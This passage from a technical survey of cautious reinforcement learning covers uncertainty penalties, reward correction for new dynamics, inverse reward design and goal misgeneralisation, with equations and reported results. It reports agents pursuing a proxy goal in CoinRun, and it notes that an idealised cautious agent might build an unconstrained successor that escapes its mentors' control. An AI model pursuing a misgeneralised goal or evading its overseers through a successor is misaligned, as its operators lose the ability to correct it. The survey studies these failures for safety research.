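| Task | Training environments | Hardest target | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Pole drops below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
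| Drive round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | Car touches the road edge |
| Run (half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot) | One joint disabled, chosen at random | Front foot disabled, new to the agent | Head touches the floor |
| Rotate two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | A ball drops |

The main comparison agent used the same kind of model and kept training it in the target environment, but without any caution. In the driving task at the greatest width, only the agent with the catastrophe penalty learned to make the turn, by going slowly and swinging wide. The others hit the road edge in nearly every trial. In the robot hand task, the penalty led to higher rewards than plain fine-tuning on five of the six ball sizes and fewer dropped balls on all six.

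The half-cheetah earned about 1,400 with the catastrophe penalty, near 1,200 with plain fine-tuning and only about 750 with the worst-half rule. An agent trained against an adversary, with twenty times as much practice, also came near 1,200, but it had a catastrophe in every trial. In the hand task, the worst-half rule also dropped more balls than plain fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for the cheetah at least, pessimism about reward is not enough to keep the robot from landing on its head. Like variance penalties, the rule has the weakness of depending on the reward to reflect the danger.

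For poles of length 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in nearly every trial, and caution only delayed the fall. With familiar poles and cars, the catastrophe penalty slightly reduced reward.

Each reward figure is the best episode so far, averaged over ten random starts. It shows what an agent could do after ten or fifteen rounds of practice, but little about its typical early run, which is what operators worry about. The catastrophe counts are better evidence of safety. By that measure, the penalty did well with the cars and the hand but hardly helped with the longest poles.

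### Penalising the uncertainty itself

Often there is no sandbox to train in, and the policy has to learn from a fixed log of what an earlier controller did. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning. One approach is to learn a model of the dynamics from the log and train the policy inside it, but the policy then tends to exploit errors in the model that overestimate reward. For example, if no logged run went near a pillar, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through it, the policy will learn to drive at the pillar.

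Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, the penalised return inside the model is a floor under the policy's true return. The proof swaps the real dynamics for the model's one step at a time. Imagine a run that follows the model for $k$ steps and reality after that, and another that follows the model for $k+1$ steps. They differ in a single transition, so their returns differ only by the error in the expected value of the next state. Adding up these differences over all $k$ gives

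$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V(s')]\Big)$$

where $J$ is the true expected return, $\hat d$ is the policy's occupancy measure inside the model, and $V$ is the true value of a state under the policy. Now let $u$ be an upper limit on the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. The bracket then cannot exceed $V_{\max}u$ in size, and with $\lambda = \gamma V_{\max}$,

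$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat d(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the return of $\pi$ in the model with the reduced rewards. Since $\hat d$ also comes from the model, the agent can compute this lower bound without acting in the environment.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $V_{\max} = 10$ and $\lambda = 9$. A familiar route has a predicted return of 6, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, so the floor is 6 − 0.9 = 5.1. A new route has a predicted return of 8, but the error may be as high as 5%, so its floor is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. The robot takes the familiar route, although the new one may be worth 8.

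Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The factor is two because the model may underestimate a policy's return by as much as the total penalty, which is then subtracted as well. The controller that produced the logged data mostly visits states where the model predicts well, so its total penalty should be small, and the learned policy should perform about as well or better.

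All of this depends on $u$ covering the error, which nobody can check from the log. In practice, Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They say that this choice has no guarantee, and they leave $\lambda$ to the user. It measures predicted spread rather than disagreement between networks, so the patchy floor incurs a penalty even though all five networks predict 2 metres with a variance of 0.25. Yu and colleagues wanted the penalty to cover chance as well as ignorance, but accounts of MOPO often leave this unclear. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic (due to ignorance), which fits many of MOPO's successors better than the original.

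One test used logs of a half-cheetah running and rewarded the new policy for jumping. The best logged run scored 1,809 under the new reward, MOPO scored 4,017, and the same method without the penalty scored 2,971. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, and MOPO scored 2,531, against 14 without the penalty. The dynamics were the same as in the logs, so these tests show only that the method copes with parts of the environment that the logs barely cover. On a standard benchmark, MOPO was the best method on all three datasets of mixed quality. But on one set of expert and mediocre hopping runs it scored 23.7, against 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitating the log.

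*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) comes closer to the kind of transfer needed on a wet floor. It pretrains a legged robot's policy in a simulator, adapts a learned model to a batch of real-world runs, and then fine-tunes the policy inside that model with a penalty on predicted uncertainty. According to the paper, the real runs must cover the regions the policy will explore, because data from one good policy is too narrow and the model makes plausible but wrong predictions outside it. In a MOPO-style setup for another legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the model's predicted reward and the reward in simulation, and also lowered the predicted reward.

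A blunter alternative is to end a simulated run as soon as the networks' predictions differ too much. Without this cut-off, performance fell below the baseline in an experiment in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because the policy can then take a few uncertain steps and return to more certain ones.

There is some doubt about why these penalties help. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that such methods can fail even when the model is perfect. Simulated runs are usually short, and the agent learns from estimated values of the states where they end. It never gets to correct those estimates, so they can stay far too high. A penalty may help partly by keeping the policy away from such states. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline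 Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty. They train an agent with a memory across many plausible models, in simulated runs of several hundred steps, so that it learns to identify which model fits. Their method is competitive with the leading cautious ones and set new records on seven datasets. A penalty on uncertainty is therefore not the only way to learn safely from a log, though an agent that adapts by observing what happens must still avoid serious failures while it observes.

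### Rewards corrected for the new dynamics

If the agent can practise freely in the source environment and has a little experience of the target, it can compare the two directly. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, add a correction to the reward for every transition the agent makes during practice:

$$\Delta r = \log p_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a) - \log p_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a)$$

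A transition that happens half the time in the source and 5% of the time in the target has a $\Delta r$ of $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and one that is equally likely in both has a $\Delta r$ of 0. The formula comes from requiring the agent's practice runs to resemble high-reward runs in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues weight each possible target run by the exponential of its total reward, then minimise the KL divergence between the distribution of practice runs and this weighted distribution. The probability of a run is a product over its steps, so taking the logarithm gives a sum with three terms per step: the ordinary reward, a bonus for varied actions, and $\Delta r$.

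The agent does not need to know either set of probabilities. It trains one classifier to estimate from $(s,a,s')$ whether a transition came from the source or the target, and another to estimate this from $(s,a)$ alone. The correction $\Delta r$ is the first classifier's log-odds for the target minus the second's. If the first gives odds of 1 to 9 for the target and the second gives even odds, the evidence for the source comes from the next state, and $\Delta r$ is about −2.2. If both give 1 to 9, the agent just takes that action in that state more often in the source, and $\Delta r$ is zero. With only the first classifier, the method did considerably worse.

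The tests used three simulated robots that had a crippled joint only in the target, plus a cheetah that had an obstacle behind it only in the target. On three of the four tasks, the method, called DARC, matched or beat ordinary learning in the target with five to ten times less target experience. Plain fine-tuning did equally well on two of the simpler tasks.

Another experiment gave a humanoid no task reward. In the source environment, a fallen robot could continue to the end of a 300-step run, while in the target a fall ended the run. The correction penalised continuing after a fall because this was impossible in the target, so the agent learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole run. This approach to safety is attractive because nobody had to design a danger penalty, but it relied on the target ending the run when the robot fell.

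The correction generally measures how much the dynamics change, not how dangerous the change is. Its average over outcomes in the source environment is minus the KL divergence between the source and target outcome distributions, so it is never positive. Suppose an action makes the robot slip 50% of the time in the source but only 10% of the time in the target. The average correction is −0.51. If the figures are reversed, the average is −0.37, so the penalty is smaller even though the action has become more dangerous.

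The formula also has no separate weight for caution. The scale of the rewards determines how cautious the policy is, so multiplying all the rewards by 100 makes the correction almost irrelevant.

The guarantee assumes that anything possible in the target is also possible in the source, and that the best target policy would earn about as much in the source. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the method worked best when the source allowed many ways to do the task and only some of them failed in the target. The method also has to collect target experience with a policy that is still learning, and its formula includes no safeguard for the robot during those runs.

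Later work avoids those runs by learning from two logs. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a setting in which the agent has a large log from the source, a small one from the target and the same reward in both. A typical test, in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses about a million transitions from robots with altered joints or bodies, plus a tenth of a standard dataset from the target robot. A method called DARA applies the reward correction in this setting, according to *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), while other methods discard the source transitions that fit the target badly.

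Several recent methods repair or replace the source data instead of penalising it. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) rewrites the actions and rewards in source transitions to suit the target dynamics, then keeps the transitions that are consistent with a model of the target. It consistently outperformed earlier methods, often by a wide margin. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new data and tests the resulting policies with gravity or friction scaled by factors from 0.1 to 5. However, *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that policies trained with this family of methods are fragile if the dynamics change again after training.

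### Staying on familiar ground or treading carefully

MOPO and DARC both make the agent prefer places where its old experience still applies, whereas CARL penalises only predicted catastrophes. The new route in the MOPO example, with a predicted return of 8 and a floor of 3.5, would keep its full score of 8 under CARL if no network predicted a catastrophe on it. This difference matters a lot for a robot in a new building, where almost everything is a little unfamiliar. MOPO has the advantage of needing only a log, and it restricts the policy less than methods that tie it to the logged actions, as in the jumping cheetah example.

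*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for uncertain dynamics to the safety cost used when training robots in simulators. Engineers commonly train a policy across many random settings of properties such as friction and mass, a method called *domain randomisation*, and require the average safety cost to stay within a budget. This average can underestimate the cost for the real robot. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the gap between simulated and real dynamics in the states the policy visits. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, so they simulate each action under several settings, add up the variances of the resulting next states, and add $\lambda$ times this sum to the safety cost. Actions with uncertain outcomes therefore use up more of the safety budget, so the policy can take some of them but must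 limit how often it does.

The method kept a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 within their limits. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but badly exceeded them on both real robots. The car also earned more reward with the method, because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot its target. In simulated tests, eight settings per action were enough to stay within the limits and added little to the training time.

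A newer method lets the agent work out which environment it is in. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a network to summarise recent transitions and give the summary to the policy as an extra input. The agent at first judges actions by their worst outcomes, then becomes less cautious as the summary becomes more accurate. They compared the method with others on 64 new environments for each of two tasks.

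| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| One training environment | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |

Only Han and Feng's agent met both limits. Its lead over SPiDR in driving reward is uncertain, since the standard deviations are 161 and 200. When Han and Feng removed the early caution in the navigation task, the cost exceeded the limit at first, then fell as the agent learned about its surroundings. They tested the agent only in simulation, so it has no real-world results yet like those from the race car and the Go1.

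The theory is weakest at the start of deployment. Han and Feng prove that a safe level of caution exists once the agent has collected enough transitions, but before then safety depends on calibration in simulation. They also assume that the real environment lies within the range of the simulated ones and stays fixed. They leave environments that change during deployment, such as a road that turns icy halfway through a journey, to future work.

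### When every network is wrong in the same way

Suppose the robot's networks have trained only on dry floors, and their inputs are its position, its speed and the action. Those inputs look the same on a wet floor, so all five networks wrongly predict a normal stop and their disagreement is zero. CARL's penalty is then $\lambda \times 0$, and raising $\lambda$ has no effect. MOPO's lower bound on the return also fails, because $u$ no longer covers the model's error. If a route has a predicted return of 8 and no estimated uncertainty, MOPO's bound is 8 even if the actual return is much lower.

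Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested something very similar. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three networks predict the next camera image in the compressed form that a fixed image encoder produces. Khan and Šiljak changed the environment partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. The table gives the ratios.

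| Change | Error in predicted block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became nearly three times worse, but the networks agreed with each other more. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times its normal level, came from a change in the lighting that did not affect the physics.

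The networks received three successive frames, so they could in principle have detected the block sliding. When Khan and Šiljak removed all the motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by a few percent at most. The networks had never learned to use the block's motion because, in training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it and friction was always the same, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough for prediction. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because networks that all ignore the motion have no basis for making different predictions.

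The study was small, with three lightly trained networks and one task, and Khan and Šiljak do not claim that MOPO or related methods fail in the same way. The main finding about motion held, though, for the fully trained, publicly released version of the model. Disagreement was also somewhat useful under normal conditions. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a simulated run, which is a problem for planners that look 25 steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes a related failure in another type of model, whose simulated runs drift towards familiar states, so disagreement can shrink as the runs depart from reality.

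CARL would train on varied floors, which Khan and Šiljak expect would fix their example. But such training covers only what the designers thought to vary. SPiDR has the same limit, because an effect that all of its simulators leave out cannot make their predictions differ.

Evidence from the target environment is more reliable. DARC's classifiers compare real transitions with simulated ones, and Han and Feng's agent infers its environment from the effects of its recent actions. A simpler check compares each prediction with the outcome. In the block-pushing test, this one-step error roughly doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell. The check works only after the robot has acted. A robot that brakes gently at the start of a corridor may detect a wet floor in time, but one that reaches an unmarked stairwell might not register a large error until it falls.

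## Caution when the value of a new situation is unknown

A robot may be able to predict exactly where an action will take it but be unable to determine whether it should go there. Suppose its dynamics networks correctly predict that it will cross a strip of green tiles normally, so a penalty on unfamiliar dynamics is zero. The tiles may still be freshly laid and easy to ruin, and the reward function has no entry for them because its designers didn't anticipate them.

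### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt. She writes a reward that sends it to a target quickly and keeps it off the grass. After deployment the robot finds lava in its environment, and if it optimizes her reward as written, it may drive into it.

Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, gathered only in the environment she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

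$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of reward weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the list she would want on reflection, and $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals the robot collects in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in entropic utility.

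Suppose Alice chooses between two rewards. One penalises grass, so the robot takes the path, and the other doesn't, so the robot cuts across the grass. If she wants to protect the grass, the path is worth 5 to her and the shortcut 3. If she doesn't care about grass, the path is still worth 5 but the shortcut is worth 6. With $\beta = 1$, she includes the grass penalty with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^3) = 0.88$ in the first case and $e^5/(e^5+e^6) = 0.27$ in the second. Finding the penalty in her reward therefore multiplies the odds that she cares about grass by about 3.3.

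Neither run touches lava, so neither probability depends on whether she would find lava harmless or disastrous. Reading her reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, even if the reward includes a number for lava.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out. If its belief is spread evenly around zero, lava is worth zero on average, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of possible weights $w_i$ from the robot's belief and choose the route with the best worst case:

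$$\max_{\text{route}}\ \sum_t\ \min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

This version takes the lowest sampled value separately at each step. They also tried using a single worst sample for the whole route, which is less cautious. Suppose one sample values lava at −5 and ice at +1, and another reverses the two. A route over one cell of each scores −4 under either sample, but −10 if the planner takes the minimum at each step. The step-by-step version was much more reliable in their tests, probably because it works even when no single sample gives everything a low value.

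A worst-case planner also needs a sensible zero point. If the programmers happen to encode one option as all zeros, it scores 0 under every sample, and the planner picks it unless the alternative scores above 0 under every sample. Subtracting the average features of the training run worked best in the tests, and it makes familiar behaviour the default.

The experiment used a training map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were 5% lava, all laid out as grids. In the easy version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In a harder version, it had 50 noisy sensor readings, and the experimenters fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. All methods did considerably worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which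 had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target and sometimes chose target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would help, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such questions. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates. For example, if the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, there might be no set of weights that expressed what Alice wants.

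### Planning for the worst few rewards

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) need no model of the designer. They train an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards instead of dynamics, using data from the familiar environment. The agent then improves its policy in rounds:

1. Draw $N$ reward networks from the ensemble.
2. Score the current policy under each of them.
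3. Keep the $k$ networks that give the lowest scores.
4. Adjust the policy to do better under those $k$, and start again.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of crossing the green tiles as 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2, and going round them is worth 0. An ordinary agent uses the mean, 0.4, and crosses. An agent with $k = 2$ averages the two lowest estimates, gets −0.5, and goes round. At $k = 3$ the average is 0, which ties with going round, and at $k = 4$ it is 0.25, so the agent crosses. The gap between the mean and the average of the two lowest estimates, here 0.9, corresponds to the penalty in the penalised objective.

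For large $N$, this measure approaches conditional value at risk, except that the tail consists of unfavourable reward functions instead of unlucky runs. The difference matters in their tasks because the rewards are deterministic, so penalising the spread of returns would have no effect.

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly. An eleventh action, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues interpret as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing. With a single reward network, it asks for help less than 2% of the time, because at least one of the network's ten unreliable predictions for the digits is nearly always above 0.25. With $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, it asks for help on 29% of the clothing pictures. This rises to 89% if it computes a separate policy for each picture, since the network that predicts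 the lowest rewards for boots may predict fairly high rewards for shirts. The agent learned that the eleventh action was safe without being told, because all the networks predicted the same reward for it.

Later tasks make the cautious choice harder to find:

- Every label has the same average value for a random guess, but higher-numbered labels have more to win and lose. Calling a picture "0" gains 1 or loses 0.22, while calling it "9" gains 10 or loses 1.22. On clothing, the cautious agents systematically chose lower numbers.
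- Help is available only when a signal is on, and asking at other times is the worst possible action. The cautious agents asked often when the signal was on and essentially never when it was off.
- A car earns 1 for each space it moves forward. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road, and then they start to appear on the road. Ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed. Cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the reward networks had generalised from crashes in the ditch.

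This caution depends on the networks having learned the ordinary task well. When they trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, lowering $k$ did not make the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't seen enough examples for their estimates of the value of help to converge on 0.25. With 10% of the digits, lowering $k$ had an even stronger effect than with all the digits.

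The method assumes that the agent knows the dynamics exactly. The implementation also keeps a table of all states and evaluates the policy exactly in every round, so it would need approximations in a larger environment.

### A prior with room for disaster

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes that a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but could reduce them to as low as $-L$.

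The agent has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted policies. It normally maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, but it gives control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. The value is a discounted average of future rewards, so if $p$ is the agent's probability that a reward of $-L$ is about to begin and last forever, the value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

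This reaches −1 at $p = 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

Novelty raises $p$ through the prior. For any rule such as "the first time the robot touches a green tile", some program simulates a world that behaves normally until the rule applies and gives a reward of $-L$ from then on. This world fits all past experience, so the agent can't rule it out before touching a green tile. The prior gives this world more weight when the rule is shorter. Ebtekar and Cohen call a moment novel when a short rule applies for the first time at that moment.

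Their safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program and

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to name the event in advance, which is a large advantage over a list of danger zones. But $L$ has to double for each extra bit in the description, and nobody knows the constant $C$. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentors, who may have to take over in situations they would never have got into themselves.

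The agent also hands control to a mentor at random to learn what the mentors know. At step $t$ it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each handover lasts slightly longer as $t$ grows. At the millionth step, the probability is 1% and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a handover lasts about 23 steps. A mentor is therefore still in control nearly a fifth of the time, but this share eventually shrinks to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match or beat its best mentor at almost all steps. The number of exceptions over $T$ steps grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$ at most.

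Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed a more complicated agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models. Its performance guarantee did not specify how quickly the agent would improve. A post about the paper, with the same title, notes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it is unclear whether the agent would be useful when pessimistic enough to be safe.

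The same doubt applies to the newer agent, which no computer can run exactly. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve anything its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might not be able to stop the successor.

### Nearly everything is new in some way

An agent that avoided all novelty would do nothing, because no two situations are exactly alike. For example, every image from a robot's camera contains a combination of pixels that the robot has never seen.

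Inverse reward design treats a feature as new only if the written reward leaves its value uncertain. A new arrangement of grass and dirt doesn't make the agent cautious, because the training map already provided evidence about both.

In experiments by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, every test digit was a new image, but even the most cautious agents asked for help on at most 2% of them, and all the agents named 96% to 99% correctly. A new image affects the policy only if the reward networks disagree enough to change the best action.

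Ebtekar and Cohen's answer is mathematical. They give each moment a novelty score, which is the probability that a random program watching the agent's history would halt at exactly that moment. A program halts at most once, so the scores over a whole lifetime add up to less than 1, and fewer than 1,000 moments can score above 0.001. They also bound the expected number of steps on which low predicted value brings in a mentor:

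$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. If $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the true environment takes a 100-bit program to describe, the limit is about 690,000 steps. That is a lot of supervision, but it is finite. The score does have some odd consequences. "Stop at step one million" is a short program, so that step counts as somewhat novel even if nothing has changed.

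These replies show that an agent can ignore most novelty, but each relies on a way of describing situations. The feature list, how the networks generalise or the programming language determines which differences count, and it may leave out the one that matters.

### When the wrong goal looks familiar

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents avoided obstacles as competently as before, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

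This is *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from Alice's mistake because the reward was correct in both versions of the game, but "go right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin" on every training level. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

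Inverse reward design handles one case of this kind well. In another experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. Training had not shown which sensor the reward should depend on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The same reasoning would separate the coin from the end wall if both were listed as features and the agent planned from its belief about rewards. The CoinRun agents had no such list and followed a trained network.

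Sampling the worst few rewards is less promising, because reward networks can share a mistake just as dynamics networks can. If all five have learned that reaching the end wall earns reward, changing $k$ makes no difference. Langosco and colleagues trained only one kind of agent, but its behaviour was consistent across random starts, so the members of an ensemble could easily all learn the same wrong goal. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' most cautious agent made a milder mistake of this kind. The letters it failed to ask for help with were usually ones that resembled digits, such as "o" or "s".

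In theory, Golden Handcuffs should detect the problem. "The agent has just passed a coin" is a simple event that never happens in training, so with a large enough $L$ a mentor would have to pass a coin first. But that argument requires a prior over all programs, and a practical version would have to use a neural network's forecast of value. In CoinRun, the network that forecasts return gave high values near the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. A safety trigger based on this forecast would probably not go off as the agent ran past the coin.

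In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert, another agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next action raised its score, but it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better. Using an anomaly detector on the agent's internal features to decide when to ask worked only about as well as asking at random.

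To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the raw image and called on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The other received only the agent's internal features and called less often with a coin in view (6.1% of steps) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to call near ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, in which case no uncertainty measure based on them could detect that the coin has moved. Both controllers still scored far above every other method, so the expert was useful and the difficulty was deciding when to call it.

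### Separating the goals during training

A little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%.

The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from a proxy goal. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed about 10% of these levels to learn the true goal in two of the three gridworlds, and 1% in the third. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that earns nothing on those levels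 loses at most 0.01 in average return, and training may never correct the error.

Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal then faces mostly levels where it loses the full point. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under the true goal, whichever levels it meets in deployment. In practice, the strongest version, which calculated regret exactly, kept the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the wrong one. But when the adversary had to estimate regret, the method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex gridworld.

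The theorem assumes that the adversary can reach the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there. The method therefore suits CoinRun, where the designers know they want the coin. It does not help with the green tiles, because more practice on them would only reinforce a reward that leaves them out.

Some other methods need no extra reward information. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* (2023) kept training on levels where the coin had been moved. It received no rewards on these levels, but learned to get the coin by extrapolating several candidate goals. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees as policies, so that people can read the rules and spot a misgeneralised goal before deployment.

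It may also be possible to predict from an agent's training history which wrong goal it will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, nearly all new combinations. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of objects for each agent, fitted to some of its choices, correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

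Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Such predictions could warn operators about a wrong goal even if the agent shows no uncertainty, but so far the model has worked only for one network design in small mazes.

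## Choosing the weight on caution

Someone has to choose a caution weight for each of the penalties described so far. A robot drives through danger as if it had no penalty if the weight is too small, and it may never reach its goal if the weight is too large.

### A rate of exchange

The weight $c$ is the amount of return the agent will give up to lower its penalty by one unit. In the two-route example, the robot takes the long route only if $c$ is above 16.7. If the designers double every reward, the routes are worth 20 and 14, the danger shares stay the same, and the threshold rises to 33.3. A robot with $c = 20$ therefore switches from the long route to the short one, even though $c$ has not changed.

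If the rewards double, the weight $\beta$ on a variance penalty must be halved to keep the same balance between reward and caution, because the variance quadruples while the mean return only doubles. An agent that maximizes its average return over the worst 10% of runs needs no adjustment, because that average also doubles.

Weights on different penalties can't be compared. In the two-route example, the robot switches routes at a weight of 16.7 if the penalty is the danger share, about 2.0 if it is a log barrier with a limit of 25%, and 300 if it is the squared excess over a limit of 10%. An agent with a reported weight of 300 on one penalty may well be less cautious than an agent with a reported weight of 2 on another.

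### Trying several values

The simplest way to choose a weight is to try several in a simulator. Gimelfarb and colleagues did this in the four-room test described earlier and with their simulated arm. At each step the arm earns 1 point minus four times the distance from its tip to the target. Some targets lie at the centre of a danger region with a radius of 0.06, where the arm has a 3.5% chance of losing 3 points at each step.

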